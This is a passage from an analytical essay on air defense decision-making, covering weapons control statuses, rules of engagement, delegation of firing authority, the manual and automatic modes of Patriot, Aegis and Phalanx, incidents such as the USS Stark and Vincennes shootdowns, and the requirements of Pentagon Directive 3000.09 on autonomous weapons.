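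At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear," and the soldiers took off their helmets and other protective gear. About 20 minutes later an Iranian drone came through the roof of the command post in Kuwait, according to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Soldiers described a "unique sound" for about ten seconds before it hit. The Army's investigators found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone, and that "no alarm sounded before its impact." According to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), an unnamed US official identified it as a jet-powered Shahed.

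Neither a more permissive weapons control status nor ready launchers would have helped, because there was no track to fire at.

The "all clear" reassured soldiers on the basis of that absence. The Joint Chiefs want such announcements to tell forces that a warning was false or that the threat no longer exists. How strongly an empty radar screen supports that conclusion depends on how likely the radar was to detect a threat. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a drone is approaching. If the sensors detect nine drones in ten, an empty screen lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they detect one in five, it falls only to about 8 percent, and soldiers who take off their helmets are in nearly as much danger as before.

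Accounts differ on how good the port's sensors were. The Army maintains that all US bases and installations in Kuwait had layered defenses against ballistic missiles and drones, but officers told the Associated Press that commanders had known the port lacked defenses against drones. The officers also said an attack there had seemed increasingly likely, but according to the Army's report, intelligence had suggested the port was an unlikely target. Times Republican's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) notes that the Army's assessment conflicts with some of the sworn statements in its own report. The Army has redacted so much of that report that outsiders cannot judge what the "all clear" was based on.

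The soldiers had been in and out of the bunkers since the previous night, and a headquarters cannot run supplies for a war if its staff shelter all day. With separate warnings for missiles and drones, a base could end its missile alarm but keep its drone warning at red, so that people go back to work but keep their protective gear on and stay near shelter. That might have reduced the injuries at Port Shuaiba, though it would probably have done little for the soldiers directly under the part of the roof that the drone hit.

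## Rules of engagement and who may authorize fire

Under any weapons control status, a crew may fire only as the current rules of engagement allow. Changing the rules can therefore change which aircraft the crew may shoot at, even if the status stays the same. Suppose a battery on weapons tight is watching a neighboring country's fighters patrol the border. On Monday it may fire only if one of them attacks or is about to. On Tuesday the battery's government declares the neighbor's air force hostile, and the battery, still on weapons tight, may now fire at any of those fighters, including one on its way home.

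### Self-defense and declared enemies

The standing American rules date from June 2005. Army lawyers described that edition as current in *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), and the Air Force still cited it in 2025. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request.

The rules allow a unit to fire in self-defense against a hostile act or hostile intent, even on weapons hold. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the authorities designate. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so a crew may fire before the attacker does. Commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent, and "imminent" here "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

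The rules also list innocent explanations that commanders should consider before firing at an aircraft in self-defense. The aircraft may be civilian, lost, in distress, hijacked, or carrying a defector. When feasible, fighters should intercept an unidentified aircraft and look at it. The signs of hostile intent that apply to aircraft are blacked out, as are the conditions under which area air defense commanders may direct an engagement.

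Officers from Britain, Canada and Australia and a retired American officer wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which gives unclassified examples that any country can use. The handbook lists actions that may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances, including flying an attack profile, closing to within weapon range, illuminating a ship with radar and failing to respond to a query or warning. An airliner whose route passes over a warship can innocently come within weapon range and miss a radio call. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has the same purpose.

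Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, American units may attack it without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. A crew then has to judge whose aircraft it is facing instead of what the aircraft is doing. A friendly jet flying peacefully away from a battery is fairly safe when the crew may fire only in self-defense, but after a declaration, misidentifying the jet is enough to get it shot down.

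### Measures that commanders can add separately

Numbered supplemental measures adapt the American standing rules to a mission. Measures 001 to 099 require the approval of the secretary of defense, and measures 100 to 199 require the approval of a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run American operations around the world. Lower commanders may use the rest unless a superior withholds them. This last group includes the air defense measures, whose text is blacked out.

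A commander at any level may also make the approved rules stricter without asking first, but must notify the secretary of defense as soon as practicable. The requirement makes sense because stricter rules can also lead to deaths, and the people who approved the original rules may not expect the change.

The American rules are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted or reserved for higher approval. Under the rules of Cole and colleagues, by contrast, commanders must assume that they may not take an action the rules don't mention, except in self-defense. An American battery could therefore be allowed to take an unlisted action that an allied battery is forbidden to take.

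The three weapons control statuses form a ladder, because each allows everything that the stricter ones do. Rules of engagement have no such order. Cole and colleagues offer a menu of numbered rules, and several affect air defense:

| Rule | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30A | Permits attacks on declared hostile forces in a named area | More targets |
| 31A | Requires visual identification, binoculars included | Stricter evidence |
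| 31C | Requires a chosen number or combination of 13 kinds of evidence | Depends on the choice |
| 57E | Permits force against named units that enter a zone and don't leave when warned | More targets, after a warning |
| 60D | Permits crews to use fire control radar as a warning | One more step before firing |
| 102A | Forbids air-to-air engagements beyond visual range | Less reach for fighters |

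Suppose one force operates under 30A and 31A, and another under 57E and a version of 31C that allows radar evidence. The first may attack an enemy bomber flying home in plain view, but not an intruder that appears only on radar. The second may fire at the intruder if it ignores a warning in the zone, but not at the bomber, which is outside the zone. Neither set of rules is stricter than the other, so a crew would learn very little from an order to "loosen the rules". Five independent yes-or-no measures allow 32 combinations, compared with three weapons control statuses.

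A rule that requires two kinds of evidence protects a friendly or civilian aircraft only if the two are unlikely to be wrong together. Rule 31C, for example, could require an IFF response and the track's origin and behavior. An operator who already believes a track is a fighter because of the airfield it came from may be quicker to accept a doubtful IFF reading.

Allies in one force may also have different rules. In a sample chart by Cole and colleagues, two of four countries may fire warning shots freely, one needs permission from higher authority, and one may not fire them at all. Some countries treat unit self-defense as an obligation, others only as a right. Even if a coalition commander puts every ship on weapons tight, the ships may respond differently to the same aircraft.

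### Changing the rules by message

To change NATO's rules, a commander sends a formal request, a higher authority replies with an authorization or refusal, and commanders put an authorized rule into effect with an implementation message. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, approves the rules for an operation. NATO's catalog of rules has limited distribution, but Cole and colleagues provide models of the same three messages.

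Each model message has a serial number and up to five paragraphs: the reasons, the new rules, the rules canceled, the rules still in force, and any remarks. The fourth paragraph repeats every rule still in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest message. A request must also explain what would happen if the authority refused it.

In one worked example, a naval force enforcing sanctions requests two new rules. One would allow deadly force against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and the other would let ships enter a country's territorial sea to stop smugglers. The higher commander approves the first but refuses the second because diplomacy is under way. The force commander could hardly have judged the effect on diplomacy without help, which is a good argument for requiring commanders to request such permissions from a higher level.

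The example also contains a mistake. The authorization's first paragraph approves rule 20C, which was already in force, but the next paragraph approves 20D, the rule the force had requested. A reader can catch the error because the message includes the full text of 20D. If a controller made a similar mistake by radio, saying "free" instead of "tight," the crew would have nothing to check it against unless it asked for a repeat.

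A voice order changing the weapons control status takes a few seconds and needs no written justification. That speed is necessary when missiles are already on their way. A formal message is slower, but its serial number makes a lost message easier to notice, since a unit that receives number seven after number five knows it has missed one.

The two methods overlap, however. An authority can approve a rule but retain it, meaning nobody may use it until a named commander activates it. Cole and colleagues expect that commander to give approval by the quickest appropriate means and confirm it formally afterward, so a dangerous rule that governments debated for weeks can take effect with one radio call.

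### Who may identify, commit and engage

Engagement authority is the last in a sequence of three powers that air defense commanders can keep or delegate. Identification authority is the power to label a track as friendly, hostile or something else. Commit authority is the power to send a fighter toward the track or assign a missile unit to target it, though neither may fire yet.

The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which advises commanders but does not bind them, says the area air defense commander may delegate these authorities to region or sector commanders. It recommends delegating them to the "lowest practical level" consistent with the rules of engagement and the air defense plan. The services often receive authority to defend their own bases against small drones.

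When a sector commander holds engagement authority, a Patriot crew that identifies a hostile aircraft must ask to fire and wait for approval before launching. Delegating that authority to the crew lets them launch without a second person's approval. The radar, software, missile, operating mode and weapons control status all stay the same, so someone looking at the launcher could not tell that a human check had been removed.

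In a hypothetical case, crews ask to fire at 100 tracks, of which 90 are attackers and 10 are mislabeled friendly aircraft. A headquarters with flight plans and a wider radar picture stops seven of the ten mistaken shots, but it answers too late for the crews to engage 12 of the attackers. Letting the crews authorize fire themselves would allow them to engage those 12 but would expose seven more friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to delegate needs to estimate both numbers. If the headquarters has only the crews' reports to go on, waiting for its answer may not prevent any mistaken shots.

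Headquarters can also run out of time when requests arrive together. A sector commander who needs 20 seconds for each request can answer 15 in five minutes. If 30 drones arrive in that time, half the requests go unanswered. Headquarters can reduce this problem by delegating authority to fire on drones while keeping authority over aircraft that might carry people. Under the Air Force advisory, the area commander sets such limits according to the threat and the complexity of the engagement.

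The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) makes brigades responsible for controlling their subordinate units' fires, so the second person may be an officer at brigade headquarters. Commanders can also take authority back, as American commanders did with Patriot in 2003. Withholding authority doesn't physically prevent an operator from firing, and the operator who shot down Flight 752 did so without permission. Crews don't need permission to defend themselves, so the meaning of hostile intent is especially important.

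### USS Stark

In 1987 Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. Iraqi aircraft often flew south over the Gulf to hit ships trading with Iran. American crews had grown used to these flights and did not expect an attack on an American warship.

On the evening of 17 May an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark. An American radar plane had already reported the jet, and the Stark was tracking it. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that an operator had asked to radio a warning while the jet was more than 40 nautical miles away. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons told him to wait. The pilot later launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles, from about 22 and 15 nautical miles. Both hit the ship, which had not fired, and 37 sailors died. Iraq called the attack a mistake.

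Sharp's investigators concluded that the existing rules of engagement had given the Stark's crew enough authority to warn the jet and then defend the ship without taking the first hit. They blamed the captain and the weapons officer, among others, for failing to use that authority. The Navy reprimanded both men, and both left the service.

The United States nevertheless revised its rules for the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 1988 review of the Vincennes investigation that the revision was meant to clarify commanders' authority to protect their ships when someone showed hostile intent. The guidance stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot and that they had a clear responsibility to protect their crews.

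There was a strong case for this. An Exocet covers 22 nautical miles in a little over two minutes, and it flies so low that a ship may not detect it until the last seconds. The Stark's radar never picked up the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one just before it hit. The aircraft that launches the missile is visible on radar for much longer, but a captain who waits for a hostile act may not know of it until the missile hits.

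The United States also tried to protect innocent aircraft. A public notice in September 1987 asked pilots near American ships to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, and warned that aircraft that failed to respond could be at risk. Much of the protection for airliners therefore depended on their pilots hearing a call and realizing it was for them.

### USS Vincennes

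On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airfield, and American intelligence had reported Iranian F-14 fighters there. The airliner climbed along a normal civil route that took it toward the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

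Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American investigation, which could check the crew's accounts against recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and answering IFF with a civilian code. But an operator had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought he had probably picked up that code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment interrogating that area as the airliner flew away. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship.

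A sailor had also checked the commercial flight timetable and failed to find Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two guns had jammed. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered a hard turn at high speed so the other could fire on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell around the combat information center.

Rogers told the task force commander that he intended to fire at the supposed F-14 if it came within 20 nautical miles. The commander agreed but told him to warn it first. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point and fired when it was about 11 miles away, less than four minutes after he learned of it. At roughly 380 knots, the airliner would have covered those 11 miles in about 105 seconds.

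American ships made 11 radio challenges, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that also investigated. Seven were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other four were on the civilian distress frequency, but the pilots either weren't monitoring it or didn't realize that the calls were for them. The ships had no equipment to listen to civilian air traffic control, where their crews could have heard the pilots. The crew took the silence as further evidence of an attack.

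### How much the revised rules explain

A rule that made ships wait until they were fired on would have saved Flight 655, whatever the crew misread. But the earlier rules probably did not require that either. If Sharp was right, they already allowed a captain to fire at an aircraft that seemed about to attack, so they might also have allowed Rogers to fire at what he believed was an F-14. Much of both versions is classified, so outsiders cannot compare them line by line.

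The change in emphasis may have mattered more than the wording. After the Stark, every captain in the Gulf knew that 37 sailors had died and two officers' careers had ended because the ship waited. That knowledge very likely affected how much evidence captains wanted before firing, but no investigation measured the effect, and Rogers held fire while the aircraft flew another nine miles after his own plan allowed him to shoot.

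The best comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby, operated under the same rules and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, so the revised rules did not make the shootdown inevitable. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

The misread data probably had the largest direct effect. The revised rules permitted fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, and a climbing airliner with a civilian code showed little sign of it. Fogarty's investigators thought that stress and a fixed expectation had led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The surface battle added to the stress by dividing the captain's attention, and to the expectation by making an attack seem the obvious purpose of an approaching Iranian aircraft. Rogers had some choice about that battle.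 American officials later acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. That is a reasonable judgment of one officer, but it does little to defend the arrangement as a whole. If a rule allows fire on apparent intent, its safety depends on how well crews can judge intent in a few minutes. The Navy had strengthened the duty to act early without giving its ships a reliable way to talk to airliners.

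The two disasters cannot show which approach saves more lives, because comparing 37 deaths with 290 leaves out any attacks that the revised rules deterred and any airliners that were nearly shot down without anyone noticing.

Rogers asked his superior, the task force commander, for approval to fire, and the commander gave it. Both officers relied on the Vincennes to identify the aircraft, and its crew had told the commander it was an F-14, so his approval was not an independent check on the identification.

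## Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

The engagement mode determines whether an air defense system needs a person's approval to fire. The Vincennes launched its missiles only after Captain Rogers decided to fire and turned a key, but the ship's Aegis combat system also has a mode that launches at certain tracks without such approval. Changing the mode does not change the rules of engagement or the weapons control status. In an automatic mode, however, the software applies whatever version of those rules someone has entered in advance.

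The names of the modes are a poor guide to what they do. Computers do most of the tracking even in a "manual" mode, and one of the Aegis modes with "auto" in its name still requires a person to act. A more useful test is what happens if the operator does nothing.

### Patriot

Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator objects. Operators mostly watch in automatic mode, although they can override the system and engage targets themselves, according to the Department of the Army's crew manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987).

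Two operators sit at consoles in a truck-mounted shelter, which is the only part of the battery staffed during an air battle. They control up to eight launchers with four missiles each, so in automatic mode two people may be supervising 32 missiles.

A crew can set identification to automatic or manual separately from the engagement mode, which gives four possible combinations. With semi-automatic engagement and automatic identification, an operator still approves each shot but may be accepting the software's identification of the target without checking it.

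The manual left the choice of engagement mode to each unit's standing procedures. According to Hawley, when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The software still included the mode, and only written instructions kept crews from selecting it.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone had authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the battle.

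That design was reasonable for Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. A country under nuclear attack will also accept a great deal of risk to stop one more warhead. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, friendly jets and drones. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

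The Army's practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. He argued for caution in 1992, but his argument had no effect. Patriot units shot down two allied jets in 2003.

His main complaint about the design is that automatic is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode." An operator might trust the software with most tracks but not with fast objects coming from the direction of a friendly airfield. The operator would want to approve shots at those objects and let the system engage the rest automatically. If the only choice is on or off, the operator must either approve every shot or try to stop the doubtful ones in time.

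"Mostly" is fair, because Hawley also describes batteries in 2003 that were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. A crew could therefore use automatic mode against missiles and semi-automatic mode against aircraft. But this works only if each target is classified correctly, as is also true of separate weapons control statuses.

### Aegis

Aegis, which links the radars, computers and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, gives crews finer control. Paul Scharre, the defense analyst who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, visited the Navy's Aegis training center and described four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, people control each engagement directly. Semi-Auto automates part of the process, and Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defense weapon) automates more of it, but both need a person to take the final action. In Auto-Special,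 the ship fires by itself unless someone intervenes.

Doctrine statements determine what the automation does in these modes. They are if-then rules that the crew writes in advance and can switch on or off. Under one hypothetical statement, the system engages a track if it is within 30 kilometers, below 50 meters, faster than 200 meters per second, closing on the ship and not answering IFF as a friend. Under another, the system might only label such a track.

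Every number in such a statement includes some tracks and excludes others. A friendly jet returning at 150 meters per second would fall outside the example statement whether or not its transponder worked, but it would be in danger if it returned low at 220 meters per second with a dead transponder. An enemy drone at 50 meters per second would also fall outside the statement, so the crew would have to deal with it another way. Lowering the minimum speed to include the drone would remove the protection the jet gets from flying slowly.

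Doctrine statements move human judgment earlier. The officers who write one decide how to treat a kind of target, perhaps days before one appears. They have time to debate the statement, test it against recorded air traffic and consult a lawyer. But they can't know that a particular damaged friendly jet will later meet all of their criteria, and the operator on watch may have only seconds to notice it.

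The earlier judgment is not always the worse one. On the Vincennes, the crew misread correct data under stress. The example statement above would not have matched an airliner at several thousand feet, although a looser one written with fighters in mind might have.

Aegis ships also have a fire inhibit switch, which works with a physical key. The ship's weapons can fire only when the switch is green, not red, whatever mode the system is in and whichever doctrine statements are active. A captain can therefore have Auto-Special ready while preventing it from launching anything.

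The switch blocks all launches until somebody turns the key, then allows every launch until somebody turns it back. It doesn't help the crew judge a particular track. Its advantage is that nobody has to understand the software to use it. An officer who sees the system about to do something strange can turn the key back without first working out which of a dozen statements is responsible.

### Phalanx

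Phalanx is a ship's last defense, a six-barreled 20-millimeter gun with its own search and tracking radars. Later versions fire about 75 rounds a second and hold about 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of fire. The gun is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometers, which a missile flying at 250 meters per second covers in six seconds.

In Phalanx's manual mode, a sailor has to press a button before the gun fires. In automatic mode, the gun fires at any object that is getting closer, is moving at a speed within set limits and could hit the ship. Phalanx doesn't use IFF, so a friendly aircraft can't protect itself by answering a query. It has to stay out of the way, or the crew has to hold the gun's fire.

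Sorted by what happens if the operator does nothing, the modes of the three systems look like this:

| System | Mode | If the operator does nothing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | No launch | Opt-in |
| Patriot | Automatic | Launch | Opt-out |
| Aegis | Manual, Semi-Auto, Auto SM | No launch | Opt-in |
| Aegis | Auto-Special | Launch, if a track meets an active statement and the switch is green | Opt-out |
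| Phalanx | Manual | No fire | Opt-in |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Fire | Opt-out |

Automatic fire from a Phalanx hit an American battleship on 25 February 1991. USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby, when Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles from the coast. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting fibers meant to draw missiles away. According to the Pentagon's later account, the Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds struck the Missouri, two to three miles away. The Pentagon recorded no injuries.

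Each ship was using a sensible defense against a real attack, but one ship's decoy became the other ship's target. Perrow called this kind of unplanned interaction complexity, and automatic fire left almost no time to interrupt it. Blocking the gun from firing along the battleship's bearing would have prevented the hits but left a gap in the Jarrett's defenses on that side.

Neither the gun nor the chaff stopped the Silkworms. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other with Sea Dart missiles after an officer, Michael Riley, decided to fire. The psychologist Gary Klein later interviewed him. American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning along a similar route, often without identifying themselves, and the missile looked much like one of them on radar. Riley had about 40 seconds. He was convinced almost at once that it was a missile, although he couldn't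 explain why. The crew learned hours later that he was right.

According to Klein, the missile flew lower than the aircraft did, so it emerged from the radar clutter near the coast later than they would have and seemed to accelerate. If so, Riley had noticed a real clue that no one had thought to write into a rule. But he also strongly expected an attack, as the crew of the Vincennes presumably did, and the same confidence could have led him to kill an A-6 crew.

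### The time budget

Riley's decision counted because there was still time to act on it. A crew can work out in advance whether that will be so:

time left for a person = time to impact − detection delay − interceptor flight time

An opt-in check, in which the crew must approve each shot, works only if the crew has enough time to decide. If there is too little time, the crew can still insist on giving approval, but it will come too late to stop the attacker.

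For a ship, the curve of the Earth often sets the time to impact. A radar can see a low-flying missile from roughly 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*) kilometers away, where *a* is the height of the radar and *b* the height of the missile, both in meters. With the radar at 15 meters and the missile at 5, that is about 25 kilometers. Suppose that the system needs 10 seconds to establish a track and that the interceptor needs 15 to reach the target:

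| Attacker's speed | Time to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (propeller drone) | 500 seconds | 475 seconds |
| 250 m/s (subsonic cruise missile) | 100 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 700 m/s (supersonic missile) | 36 seconds | 11 seconds |

These figures are generous because they apply to an interception right at the ship. A crew that wants to hit the missile at least 2 kilometers out has 8 fewer seconds against the subsonic missile and about 3 fewer against the supersonic one.

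Waiting to assess the first shot before firing a second also takes time, perhaps 5 seconds for the assessment and 15 for the second interceptor. That still leaves 55 seconds for the original decision against the subsonic missile. The supersonic missile leaves too little time for a second attempt even if the person decides instantly, so the crew would have to fire both interceptors together.

Better equipment can also allow more time for judgment. Raising the radar from 15 to 30 meters extends its view of the low-flying missile to about 32 kilometers, which adds 26 seconds if the missile flies at 250 meters per second and 9 seconds at 700. A radar aircraft overhead can add minutes. For commanders who want to keep human approval in the process, detecting the target earlier may help more than issuing a stricter order.

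How long people need is harder to establish. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004) estimated that human verification in a Patriot engagement takes 10 to 60 seconds. He put detection at about 20 seconds, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile at another 20. These are rough values based on public sources. By his estimate, 75 seconds leaves time for even a slow decision, but 11 seconds is enough only for one near the fast end of his range.

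He also put the flight times of Iraqi ballistic missiles at six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein, a longer-range Scud that Iraq had fired in 1991, and three to four minutes for the shorter-range Al Samoud of the 2003 war. If an Al Samoud flies for three minutes, subtracting 40 seconds for detection and launcher preparation and allowing 20 seconds for the interceptor's flight leaves two minutes, which is twice as long as the slowest verification.

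This seems to contradict Hawley, who thought ballistic missile engagements were too fast for people to take part in directly. The difference is partly that Bertuccelli counts time from launch. A battery gets the full three minutes only if satellites or other radars detect the launch and pass on the warning. If it learns of the missile 75 seconds before impact, the same subtractions leave 15 seconds. Hawley was also writing about every step of the engagement, including calculations that no person could do by hand. A crew can leave those to the computer and still make one yes-or-no decision, if it gets the warning early enough. There may not be time for higher command to approve the shot as well. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force insisted on authorizing each Patriot shot, which Hawley considered often impractical against ballistic missiles.

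More recent figures come from the Red Sea, where the Houthis in Yemen began attacking ships in late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded American naval forces in the region, told CBS News in February 2024 that a captain had nine to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, or about six seconds from impact at 250 meters per second, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

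A crew can approve a shot in nine to 15 seconds if it already knows what it is looking at, but that is hardly enough time to question the label on the track, call another ship and wait for the answer. The crew must make much of the decision beforehand, when it works out which approaching objects it will treat as missiles. Under these conditions, an opt-in check is closer to a doctrine statement than it appears, because the person is carrying out a rule set in advance, as a computer would.

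In automatic mode the operator's check is opt-out, so the time for a veto before launch depends on how quickly the system fires, however slow the attacker is. If the system launches two seconds after it has a track, the operator has two seconds to object, even when the attacker is a subsonic missile and the time budget would have allowed 75 seconds.

Designers could restore some of that time by having the system announce a target and hold its fire until the last useful moment. For a single subsonic missile, the operator would then have up to 75 seconds to veto the shot, and the system would still fire if a distracted crew did not respond. But the delay would rule out a second attempt, and it would be dangerous in a large attack, when the system has to start firing early to engage all its targets.

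### The case for automatic mode

Defenders of automatic mode argue that it is needed for large attacks. Hawley, despite his criticism, also considers near-autonomous operation clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive at once that people who approve each shot "could be overwhelmed." He warns against trusting a system too little as well as too much, since operators who keep interfering can stop it from doing what the situation requires.

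Suppose 12 subsonic missiles appear together, and the operator has 75 seconds to respond and needs 10 seconds to judge each missile. The operator can approve seven shots, so five missiles go unanswered even though the ship has interceptors for them. If the missiles are supersonic, the operator has time to approve only one shot. In automatic mode, the radar and the supply of interceptors limit how many missiles the ship can engage.

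On this argument, insisting on human approval isn't the cautious choice, because people on the ship or in the city behind the battery die while the operator works through the list of targets. Supporters of automatic modes can add that objects arriving in a dense group at missile speed are seldom friendly, so the operator's judgment is less useful when delay is most dangerous. The Army built Patriot to face mass air attacks in the Cold War, and a battalion of six batteries had up to 192 missiles ready to fire. That many missiles would have been of little use if a few people's reaction times limited how many the battalion could fire.

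Bertuccelli asked why crews kept using automatic mode when they knew that the radar sometimes showed false targets. One possible answer was that, as he wrote, a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft could kill fewer than ten. If the numbers were 1,000 and ten, firing would save lives on average as long as more than about one in 100 tracks identified as missiles was real.

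That is a good reason to fire on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify removing the operator, who could also fire on weak evidence. Automatic mode saves additional lives only where the operator would have been too slow or not paying attention, and it leads to deaths where the operator would have caught a mistake. An alert crew gains almost nothing from automatic mode against one subsonic missile with 75 seconds to spare, but it may gain a great deal against 12 of them.

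The difference in harm is often smaller than in Bertuccelli's comparison, and attackers can exploit automatic fire. A battery that shoots at every track meeting its criteria can use up its 32 missiles on 32 cheap decoys before the real attack arrives. An operator who suspects decoys can save some missiles by holding fire, but this risks letting a real attacker through.

Crews could also approve shots as a group, a middle option between approving 12 shots one at a time and approving none. An operator could see that all 12 tracks came from the enemy's coast within the same minute and approve the whole group in 15 seconds. The approval would still be opt-in, and it would fit within the time available for the subsonic missiles. However, the operator would not separately check a friendly aircraft caught up in the group. Systems would also need controls that let operators mark such a group quickly,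 which is the kind of influence over the machine that Hawley found missing in Patriot.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets American policy on these modes. The directive dates from 2012, and the current definitions come from its 2023 version. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous system can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system whose operators can intervene to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

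By these definitions, Patriot's semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous. Its automatic mode is operator-supervised and autonomous, as are Auto-Special and automatic fire from a Phalanx. Auto-Special isn't semi-autonomous even though Aegis crews choose the criteria in a doctrine statement, because a specific target group has to be something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The directive expressly excludes a general class or type of target, so a standing rule to fire at anything low and fast would not count as selecting a group. Approving 12 identified tracks together probably would.

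In a semi-autonomous system, the software may find, track, identify and prioritize targets and decide when to fire, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A system therefore still counts as semi-autonomous on paper if its crew approves every recommendation after a one-second glance. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised." For air defense crews, that confusion obscures whether a launch needs someone's approval or goes ahead unless someone objects.

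Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, even if they also have a semi-autonomous mode. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if their purpose is local defense of crewed installations, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, and if they select only "materiel" targets. The reasoning is much the same as in the saturation argument. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx seem to qualify when they defend against missiles.

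It is less clear whether the exemption covers automatic fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles. The directive uses the Pentagon's dictionary definition of "materiel", which is military equipment in general, so a jet could count even with a pilot inside. This matters because losing the opt-in check does the most harm when a system fires at an aircraft by mistake.

The exemption also depends on how commanders use a system after fielding. Combatant commanders must make sure that nobody employs an exempt system outside the permitted uses without specific approval. A battery in automatic mode that protects an occupied air base fits the exemption. The same battery probably would not fit if it were moved forward to ambush enemy transport planes, even though its crew would select the mode in the same way.

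The requirements for switching modes concern the design of the controls. The interface must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and give them clear feedback on the system's status and "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions." These rules address the danger that an operator who thinks the system will wait may not realize it is about to fire. They don't specify who may order the change to automatic mode, how long the system may stay in it, or which mode should be the default.

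The testing rules come closer to treating a change of mode as a hazard in itself. If a software update creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's testing office can order tests of the system's behavior in that state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need retesting. This is reasonable because switching between two modes that each work well can still cause problems, such as releasing a launch that the previous mode had been holding back.

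The directive's central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," with no minimum for seconds, information or staff. This allows flexibility, since a standard strict enough for a bomber would make Phalanx useless. But Hawley's experience with an earlier requirement, "positive human control," suggests how such wording can fail. He wrote that nobody had ever defined it clearly and that officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

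The 2023 edition was a modest update. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive didn't prohibit any particular weapon. The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Today, July 2026) still gives January 2023 as the date of the last update.

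On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it was still pending in late July. Any edition issued since then could have changed the definitions, the exemption or the rules on controls.

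## How the settings combine and how many human checks remain

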